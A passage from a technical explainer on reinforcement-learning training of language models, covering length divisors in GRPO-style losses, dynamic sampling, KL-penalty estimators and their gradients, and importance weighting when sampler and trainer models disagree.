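Dividing by the total token count removes this preference within a group, but the effect between prompts depends on which tokens the trainer counts. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the total for one group, so a prompt with 1,000-token responses counts a tenth as much as one with 100-token responses. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes DAPO's divisor as the total for the whole batch. All prompts then share one divisor, and in a large batch a single response hardly changes it, so the bias is small. The main remaining effect is that updates shrink as responses grow during training.

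A constant divisor changes only the size of the gradient, and the optimiser Adam largely cancels any constant factor. Some divisor is still convenient for keeping the loss small. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that removing the division by length makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger.

Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source PPO implementations also divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a fixed-length context, so averaging over tokens divides by a constant.

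### Tests of length and accuracy

To compare GRPO with Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses became longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, but that score depends on the whole training recipe, including the choice of model, prompt format and questions, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the two divisions.

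The experiment supports the claim that the length divisor can lengthen wrong answers. It is weaker evidence that the divisor explains the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which prompted the study. Liu and colleagues tested that model and the model it was trained from on 500 MATH questions, leaving out truncated responses. Correct responses grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If the length divisor were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown much more than correct ones, though the comparison is imperfect because the trained model also answers harder questions correctly.

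He, Luo and colleagues tested the length divisors separately, using the standard deviation in every run except full Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on CountDown, a puzzle that asks for a target number built from given numbers. Accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, in per cent, was:

| Length divisor | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B | Average |
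|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 68.0 |
| Total tokens (DAPO) | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| Constant | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| Constant, no standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 | 66.2 |
| VL Norm | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

The most biased of the three common divisors did best on CountDown, while on mathematics the three were within a point of each other. The two rows with a constant divisor differ only in whether they also divide by the standard deviation. Removing that division lowered the score by 2.6 points in one setting, raised it by 1.9 in another and made almost no difference on mathematics.

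Noise may explain the CountDown result. He, Luo and colleagues found that, across 128 responses to one question, the variance of a response's gradient grew in proportion to its length. Dividing by length keeps the noisiest responses from dominating the update. If both wrong answers in the earlier example had the same expected gradient, dividing by length would produce about a third of the variance that dividing by a constant does, for a gradient of the same size. This protection was especially valuable on CountDown because many responses ran past the length limit.

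He, Luo and colleagues propose VL Norm, which weights each response by the inverse of its length and rescales the weights to a constant total. They call this unbiased, but their proof assumes that a response's length is unrelated to its gradient. This assumption fails because the length depends on which tokens the model samples. Within a group, the version in the table gives responses the same relative weights as GRPO, so the 1,000-token wrong answer still gets a tenth of the per-token penalty. VL Norm's results therefore support using a biased divisor that controls noise well.

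*DAPO* reports a small effect in the other direction. Dividing by the total token count instead of each response's own length raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 41% to 42%. The paper presents stability as the larger benefit, because dividing by each response's length had failed to discourage long stretches of gibberish and repetition. *Tricks or Traps?*, a review of such techniques, attributes conflicting findings to differences in training data, starting models and experimental settings, all of which differ here.

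### Groups that all pass or all fail

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass probability of $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% at $p=0.5$, 43% at 0.1 and 92% at 0.01. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would have identical rewards, and 17% even of groups of 64.

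*DAPO* discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones, a procedure it calls dynamic sampling. This looks like selection by outcome, which generally biases the gradient, but here the discarded groups would have contributed zero anyway. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ produces a mixed group, $\mu(x)$ the probability of drawing that prompt, and $\bar m$ the average of $m$ over prompts. The average gradient in the refilled batch is

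$$\sum_x\frac{\mu(x)\,m(x)}{\bar m}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid x,\text{mixed}]=\frac{1}{\bar m}\sum_x\mu(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g\mid x]$$

Hard prompts reach the batch less often, but only because the groups that contributed nothing before are now left out. The prompts therefore keep the same relative weights, and the average gradient grows by a factor of $1/\bar m$, or about 1.8 when 44% of groups are uniform.

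If the trainer instead keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, every prompt fills one place in the batch, which multiplies its weight by $1/m(x)$. In groups of eight, this factor is about 1 at $p=0.5$, 1.8 at 0.1 and 13 at 0.01. With leave-one-out advantages and groups of two, the average gradient becomes $\nabla p/(2p(1-p))$, which is the gradient of half the log-odds of success. Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO resamples in this way, using 3.5 times as many samples, so its fast progress on hard prompts doesn't carry over to the published algorithm. RLinf's trainer documentation, *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)*, describes the step as "resampling until a group contains both correct and incorrect answers", which could mean either procedure.

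Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain in *DAPO*, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024. He, Luo and colleagues credit it with raising VL Norm's accuracy on CountDown from 84.7% to 91.3%. Refilling with new prompts preserves the average direction, so dynamic sampling probably helps by filling the batch with informative groups, which reduces noise, and by making the gradient larger. It requires extra generation.

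### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that subtracting the group mean systematically makes advantages too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. This seems to contradict the proof that RLOO is unbiased, since subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

Their theorem concerns only mixed groups. At $p=0.1$ with groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no correct response and drop out. The average success rate in the groups that remain is about 0.176, so the baseline is too high there. Separating correct from wrong responses shows where the error lies:

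| Average advantage at $p=0.1$, $G=8$ | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, $r-p$ | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Leave-one-out, mixed groups only | 0.90 | −0.19 |
| Leave-one-out, all groups | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Group mean, mixed groups only | 0.79 | −0.17 |

Yang and colleagues stress that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. The table confirms this for the group-mean baseline, which gives 0.79 instead of 0.90. But the shortfall is the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8, and a leave-one-out baseline removes it.

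Wrong answers in mixed groups get too large a penalty, which makes up for the wrong answers in uniform groups that get none. The average RLOO gradient in mixed groups is $1/0.57$ times the true gradient, but mixed groups occur 57% of the time, so the average over all groups equals the true gradient. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the error is zero when they average over all groups. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the policy gradient is biased.

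Conditioning on mixed groups does affect training when the trainer resamples a prompt until its group is mixed. Hard prompts then get more weight than the expected-reward objective gives them, which is the opposite of the problem Yang and colleagues set out to fix. Their remedy, HA-DW, uses the model's recent success rate to judge how hard each prompt is, then strengthens the signal from hard prompts and weakens it for easy ones. They report that adding it to GRPO and several variants improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Those gains may well be real, but they are evidence for changing the objective to give hard prompts more weight, not evidence that the original estimate was biased.

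## Penalising distance from the starting model

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective as a side effect, but many trainers also change it deliberately by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. Lambert explains that they do this because a model that learns too much from one reward can get worse at tasks outside its training.

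The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over responses from the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. Swapping the models gives a different quantity, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, here called the opposite KL. (Most papers call the first "reverse" and the second "forward", but some use the labels the other way round.) The penalised objective is

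$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and keeps the relative probabilities of different correct answers unchanged. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the best success rate is 45% at $\beta=0.5$ and 99.96% at $\beta=0.1$.

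### The penalty as part of the reward

The objective is the average of a penalised reward, $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which depends on the parameters. The gradient therefore also includes the average derivative of the penalised reward. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ varies with the parameters, so this term is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

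because the average score is zero. The trainer can compute the log-ratio of each response, subtract $\beta$ times it from the reward, hold the result constant and run REINFORCE as before. The gradient is unbiased for the KL between whole responses, and leave-one-out baselines remain valid.

### Three estimates of one number

GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL to the loss and differentiates through it. The estimates in common use come from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post about approximating the KL's value. Let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of the two probabilities of the sampled text (papers often call it $r$, which here means the reward). The estimates are

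$$K_1=-\log w,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad K_3=w-1-\log w$$

$K_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition, so its average is the KL. It is noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can give a negative estimate even though the KL is never negative. $K_2$ is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL. $K_3$ adds $w-1$ to $K_1$. This term averages to zero, so the average of $K_3$ is also the KL. $K_3$ is never negative and is usually less noisy than $K_1$.

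An unbiased value does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. The KL depends on the parameters through the quantity being averaged and also through the samples over which the average runs. Backpropagation through an estimate captures only the former. With $s$ for the score, $\nabla\log w=-s$ and $\nabla w=-w\,s$, so the average gradients are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_1]&=\mathbb{E}[s]=0\\
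\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_2]&=\mathbb{E}[-\log w\;s]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\\
\mathbb{E}[\nabla K_3]&=\mathbb{E}[(1-w)\,s]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, the factor $\pi_\theta$ from the average cancels the one in the denominator of $w$. Tang and Munos (2025) derive all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They call the effect of $K_3$ incidental because it comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. Multiplying $w-1$ by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the value estimate unbiased but multiplies the average gradient by $\lambda$.

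To check these results, suppose the reference model gives the correct token in the two-token example a probability of 0.1, and training has raised it to 0.8. Then $w$ is 0.125 for the correct token and 4.5 for the wrong one, and the scores for $z_c$ are 0.2 and −0.8. Direct calculation gives a KL of 1.363, with a gradient of 0.573. The gradient of the opposite KL is $0.8-0.1=0.7$.

| Estimate | Average value | Gradient if correct | Gradient if wrong | Average gradient |
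|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 1.363 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| $K_2$ | 1.956 | 0.416 | 1.203 | 0.573 |
| $K_3$ | 1.363 | 0.175 | 2.8 | 0.700 |

Of the three estimates, only the one with the wrong value has the right gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, attribute the mistake of using the other two as losses to choosing a loss by how well it estimates the value of the KL divergence.

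The direction of the KL also changes where training ends. The best policy under the opposite KL gives the following success rates when the reference model succeeds 10% of the time:

| $\beta$ | Intended KL | Opposite KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | practically 1 | 0.991 |

When $\beta$ is small, the KL divergence in the opposite direction is the stricter penalty, because it grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero for an answer that is likely under the reference model.

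$K_3$ fails differently when a trainer puts it in the reward. The two parts of the KL's gradient sum to the whole, so this placement gives the intended gradient minus the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction. Near the reference model, these two gradients almost cancel. At a success rate of 0.2, the penalty's gradient is less than a quarter of its intended size. Above about 0.73, it has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further from the reference model. At 0.8, for example, it is $0.573-0.700=-0.127$.

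### Whole responses and single tokens

The three derivations hold both for a whole response, with $w$ as the ratio of response probabilities, and for a single token given its prefix. For whole responses, $K_3$ is impractical because $w$ is a product over tokens and can become very large. If the reference model gives each of 500 tokens a 5% higher probability, $w$ is about $4\times10^{10}$. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that don't write strictly token by token, rejects $K_3$ because of its exponential term and uses $K_2$ instead.

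Most trainers compute an estimate at each token and add them up. For $K_1$ this changes nothing, since the token log-ratios sum to the response's log-ratio. For $K_2$ and $K_3$ it introduces another error, because the loss differentiates each token's penalty with the prefix held fixed. But earlier tokens determine which prefixes the model reaches, and so which penalties it pays later. With $u_t$ and $s_t$ as the log-ratio and score of token $t$, the full gradient is

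$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}u_k\Big)s_t\Big]$$

The per-token $K_2$ loss keeps only $u_t$ in the inner sum. Suppose the first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both models. After A, the remaining tokens have a KL of 2, and after B they match the reference model exactly. The KL of the whole response is then 1, and its gradient with respect to A's logit is $0.5\times0.5\times2=0.5$. The per-token loss has zero gradient with respect to that logit, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so it does not discourage A. Putting the log-ratio in the reward avoids this, because the response's total penalty multiplies every token's score.

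With per-token $K_3$, the prefixes are sampled from the policy, but each token's penalty is the KL in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos note that the resulting update is not part of the gradient of any established divergence between distributions over whole responses.

### DeepSeek's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies each token's $K_3$ by an importance weight, the current probability of the token divided by its probability when sampled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, had earlier pointed out that GRPO's penalty lacks this weight. On a fresh sample the weight equals 1, but its derivative is $s$, so the gradient becomes

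$$K_3\,s+\nabla K_3=(w-1-\log w)\,s+(1-w)\,s=-\log w\;s$$

The terms in $w$ cancel, and each sample gives the gradient of $K_2$. DeepSeek made the change because it found that the large weights from uncorrected $K_3$ produced noisy updates that degraded the model's output over time. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.001 under the policy, uncorrected $K_3$ multiplies its score by −499, while the corrected version multiplies it by −6.2. The corrected gradient is unbiased for the KL of a single token given its prefix, so it still leaves out the token's effect on the KL at later tokens.

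### Comparisons in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with RLOO, using fresh samples and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | intended KL | stable, best results |
| $K_1$ in the loss | zero | unstable at several settings |
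| $K_3$ in the reward | intended minus opposite KL, roughly | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | opposite KL, token by token | stable, weaker results |

At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen scored higher when trained with $K_1$ in the reward than with $K_3$ in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% and 4%.

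Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default. The comparison supports this only partly, because the same $\beta$ does not guarantee an equally strong penalty. The opposite KL can restrict the policy more, and performance fell as $\beta$ rose under both placements, so $K_3$ in the loss may have done worse only because it penalised more. Putting $K_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient, beat $K_3$ in the loss alone at $\beta=0.1$, but this test has the same limitation.

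Tang and Munos compared reward at equal distances from the reference model, which largely avoids the problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and found that the correct gradient and $K_3$ in the loss gave similar curves of reward against distance, as one would expect close to the reference model, where the two KLs are nearly equal. $K_1$ in the loss gave the least reward for a given distance, since it does not restrain the policy.

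The differences grew when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL alone. The per-token $K_3$ loss barely reduced the KL, the per-token loss with the correct gradient reduced it more, and the full gradient, which includes later costs, reduced it faster still. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline or dropping the costs of earlier tokens made the reduction even faster.

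### A conflict over the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that putting the log-ratio in the reward made training collapse on all three models they tried, although Shah and colleagues found it the best option. The likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation and RLOO does not. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by their small penalties, and the division scales these differences up into full-sized advantages.

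Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original reward, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, averaged over their six mathematics benchmarks:

| Qwen3 base model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Log-ratio in the reward | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
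| 1.7 billion | 49.5 | 50.9 | collapsed | 52.2 |
| 4 billion | 59.1 | 68.3 | collapsed | 66.6 |
| 30 billion | 64.6 | 61.8 | collapsed | 72.6 |

FRPO had a large lead at 30 billion parameters, but the ordinary loss penalty did better at 4 billion. GRPO's loss penalty normally uses $K_3$, so the comparison probably also changes the direction of the KL, in which case it can't isolate the effect of including later penalties.

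In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) find that a penalty on whole responses doesn't help in long reasoning with reliable rewards. They recommend per-token penalties instead, while acknowledging that these don't match the stated objective. Their evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an existing method with a whole-response penalty, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% for GRPO with a slowly moving reference model. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, because WARP is a separate algorithm. Noise is another possible cause, because the full gradient multiplies each token's score by a sum over all later tokens.

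The same experiments suggest that noise can matter more than bias. Zhang and Ba replaced $K_3$ with the opposite KL, calculated over the 32 most likely tokens at each position, plus a sampled correction for the rest. The two estimators have the same average gradient on fresh samples, but accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3%. Leaving out the correction biases the gradient, but accuracy was still 42.2%.

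### When to drop the penalty

Some recent training runs for reasoning use no penalty. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO's reasons for dropping it, which are to let the model explore further from its starting point and to save the memory used by the reference model. An automatic check is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy close to the starting model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adjusts the penalty's strength by subject and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best.

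Other runs need a penalty to stay stable. Zhang and Ba found that a small one was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. When Shah and colleagues trained on outdated samples, runs without a penalty became unstable, while $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss each kept training stable at $\beta=0.005$.

A trainer can also keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a running average of the policy's past parameters as the reference. Together with the 32-token calculation, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, penalise distance from the policy that generated the samples, to keep outdated data useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning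 from Human Feedback* (2026) examines periodic resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy. If each round of training reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds give the same policy as one round with $\beta/k$. In experiments, resets and a lower $\beta$ reached similar scores from the reward model, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the result depends on how training proceeds as well as on the objective.

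## Training on text from a different copy of the model

The proof that REINFORCE is unbiased assumes that responses are sampled from the exact model being updated. Large training systems almost never meet this condition, because one copy of the model (the sampler) generates responses, another (the trainer) computes gradients, and the two assign different probabilities to the same text.

### Why the two copies disagree

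Part of the disagreement is numerical and appears even when both copies have identical parameters. The sampler's software is built for fast generation and the trainer's for computing gradients, so they use different kernels (low-level GPU routines) and often different number formats. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a four-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The sampler generates a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all its tokens in parallel, so the two may add numbers in different orders.

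Developers can shrink this gap with kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, but these kernels use the GPU less efficiently. Many developers instead accept a larger gap and quantise the sampler, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it generates text faster. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it picks.

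The rest of the disagreement arises because the responses come from an older version of the model. Trainers often split a large batch into several parts and take one update on each, so every update after the first uses responses from before the model changed. Asynchronous systems also keep generating responses while the trainer works, because otherwise the hardware would sit idle until the longest response was finished. The trainer can then update the model while a response is still being generated, and again while the response waits in a queue. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured these two delays separately. When they let an 8-billion-parameter model train on older responses, early learning slowed, most clearly when they allowed a lag of up to eight updates.

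Discarding the oldest responses would shift training toward short responses and easier problems, because long responses take the longest to generate and tend to belong to harder problems. The team's method, PACE, discards responses only when the queue is too full. It also gives less weight to the generation delay if newer versions of the model still assign the text similar probabilities. PACE matched the accuracy of synchronous training, which waits for every response, with 47% less GPU time.

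### Weighting whole responses

If the trainer knows how likely the sampler was to produce each response, it can correct for the difference. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the sampler's probability of response $y$, and $s(y)$ the response's score under the trainer. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_x=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\,s(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,r(x,y)\,s(y)\big]$$

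The ratio $w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ is the importance weight. A response that the trainer would produce twice as often as the sampler gets a weight of 2. The weighted estimate is unbiased if the sampler can produce every response that the trainer can. Subtracting a baseline still adds no bias, because the weighted score $w\,s$ averages to zero over the sampler's responses.

The weights add noise, however. A common measure of how much is the effective sample size, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, compute for a batch of $B$ responses as

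$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}w_i^2}$$

If all $B$ responses have equal weights, the effective sample size is $B$. If nine responses have a weight of 0.5 and a tenth has 5.5, it is $100/32.5$, or about 3. When the weights are nearly unrelated to the gradients, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over that many samples.

Long responses cause trouble because $w(y)$ is the product of the token weights $w_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. Suppose the logarithm of each token weight scatters independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the two copies typically disagree by 2% on each token. Variances add, so over $T$ tokens the log-weight of the response has variance $\sigma^2=0.0004\,T$ and is approximately normal. Importance weights average to 1 over the sampler's responses, which fixes the mean of the log-weight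 at $-\sigma^2/2$. The average squared weight is then $e^{\sigma^2}$, and the effective share of the batch is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B}\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}=e^{-0.0004\,T}$$

| Response length in tokens | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

When responses are 10,000 tokens long, a batch of 512 has an effective sample size of about nine. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few responses mostly determine each update.

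Huang, Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH with responses generated up to ten updates earlier. Although they capped each importance weight at 8, the effective sample size collapsed. The gap between sampler and trainer then widened abruptly, and accuracy fell.

### Weighting single tokens

Most trainers avoid the product and weight each token separately. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, derive this method as an approximation. They write each token weight as $1+\delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, then

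$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The derivative of a token weight is $w_t\,s_t$, where $s_t$ is the token's score, so differentiating the sum gives the estimate

$$\hat g=r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,s_t$$

Each token's score is now multiplied only by that token's own weight. The approximation gets worse as the text gets longer. If every token weight is 1.001, the product over 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. Over 1,000 tokens, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

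This estimate is also unbiased for a different objective, which Han and Hu describe. For each position in a response, the sampler generates the tokens before it, the trainer generates the token at that position, and the sampler generates the rest. The objective sums, over all positions, how much using the trainer for that one token changes the expected reward. When the two copies are identical, its gradient equals the gradient of the expected reward.

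When the sampler and trainer differ, token weights correct for the probability of each token given its prefix, but not for how often that prefix occurs or how the response continues. If the trainer would produce a certain opening 50% of the time and the sampler produces it 1% of the time, the tokens after that opening have a fiftieth of the influence they should have. Han and Hu add that a small step up this token-weighted objective guarantees an improvement only over the sampler's policy. If the sampler is worse than the trainer, for instance because of coarse rounding, an update can make the trainer worse than it was while leaving it better than the sampler.

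### Truncation and PPO's clip

Even a single token's weight can be large. A token with probability 0.001 under the sampler and 0.1 under the trainer has a weight of 100. Practical methods therefore limit the weights. Truncation replaces $w_t$ with $\min(w_t,C)$, often with $C=2$, and masking drops every token whose weight lies outside a range such as 0.5 to 5.

PPO's clip also takes the sign of the advantage $A$ into account. PPO maximises the average of

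$$\min\big(w_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\operatorname{clip}$ moves a value outside the range to the nearest end of it, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive and the weight exceeds 1.2, the expression is stuck at $1.2A$ and the token has no gradient. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the weight is below 0.8. In all other cases, the gradient is the ordinary weighted one. The clip therefore stops the trainer from pushing a token further once its probability has moved more than 20% in the intended direction.

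All of these limits bias the gradient. Suppose the trainer gives the correct token in the two-token example a probability of 0.1, while the sampler gives it 0.02. The exact weights are 5 for the correct token and about 0.92 for the wrong one. The table shows the average gradient for the correct token's logit, first with rewards of 1 and 0, then after adding 1 to both:

| Weights | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 2 and 1 |
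|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| truncated at 2 | 0.036 | −0.018 |
| PPO's clip | 0 | −0.090 |
| none | 0.018 | −0.062 |

With exact weights, the added constant makes no difference. In every other row, it turns a gradient that was zero or pointed the right way into one that makes the correct answer less likely. The constant cancels only if the weighted score averages to zero over the sampler's responses, and limiting the weights breaks that condition. Han and Hu prove this in general for truncated, masked and clipped weights.

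Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant. Han and Hu show that the estimate needs no other centering when the weights apply to whole responses, even if the trainer limits those weights. With token weights, subtracting the mean leaves an error that varies by prefix.

### Drift and signal

This remaining error is easiest to see without any weights. Take a fixed prefix, let the sampler draw the next token and the rest of the response, and let $R$ be the final reward. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the average update from the next token is

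$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The names are Marek and Ryabinin's. The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. The drift depends on the rewards only through their mean, so it carries no information about which token was better. It vanishes when the two copies agree, because the average score is then zero. Otherwise,

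$$\mathbb{E}_q[s]=\sum_v q_v\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the direction of ordinary supervised training on the sampler's text. A positive mean reward therefore pulls the trainer toward the sampler, and a negative one pushes it away.

In the two-token example, the average score is the sampler's probability of the correct token minus the trainer's, or −0.08. The signal is $0.02\times0.98=0.0196$ whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 2 and 1. The drift is only −0.0016 in the first case but −0.0816 in the second, where it outweighs the signal.

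If every response gets the same reward, the true gradient is zero, so any average update comes from the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Suppose tokens A and B both get a reward of 1, and the trainer gives each a probability of 0.5. Rounding in the sampler lowers A's logit by 0.1, so the sampler draws A 47.5% of the time. The average update to A's logit is then $0.475-0.5=-0.025$.

If the sampler never changes, the trainer's probability for A settles at 0.475. But if the developer copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler after every update, the same rounding puts the sampler's logit for A 0.1 below the trainer's each time, so A's probability keeps falling. With a step size of 1 on A's logit, about 140 average updates reduce it to 0.1, although both tokens are equally good.

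This feedback helps explain why a model can learn safely from text generated by a very different model, yet reinforcement learning can collapse because of small rounding differences. In supervised training, the source of the text stays fixed, so the model has a fixed target to converge to. Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. With a slightly perturbed sampler that was repeatedly synchronised with the trainer, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable, and subtracting the group mean was the most stable.

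Subtracting the group mean would remove all the drift in the example with tokens A and B, since every advantage would be zero. In a longer response, it removes only part of the drift. In the earlier three-step credit assignment problem, the model succeeds 36% of the time overall and 45% of the time after a correct first step. The mean advantage after a correct first step is 0.09, which pulls the trainer toward the sampler on the tokens that follow. After an error, the mean advantage is −0.36, which pushes the trainer away from the sampler. A value network with exact predictions for each prefix would remove the drift on average, but real value networks are far from exact.

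### Subtracting the average score

Marek and Ryabinin's solution, score centering, subtracts the average score itself. The trainer replaces each token's score with

$$\tilde s_t=s_t-\sum_v q_v\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

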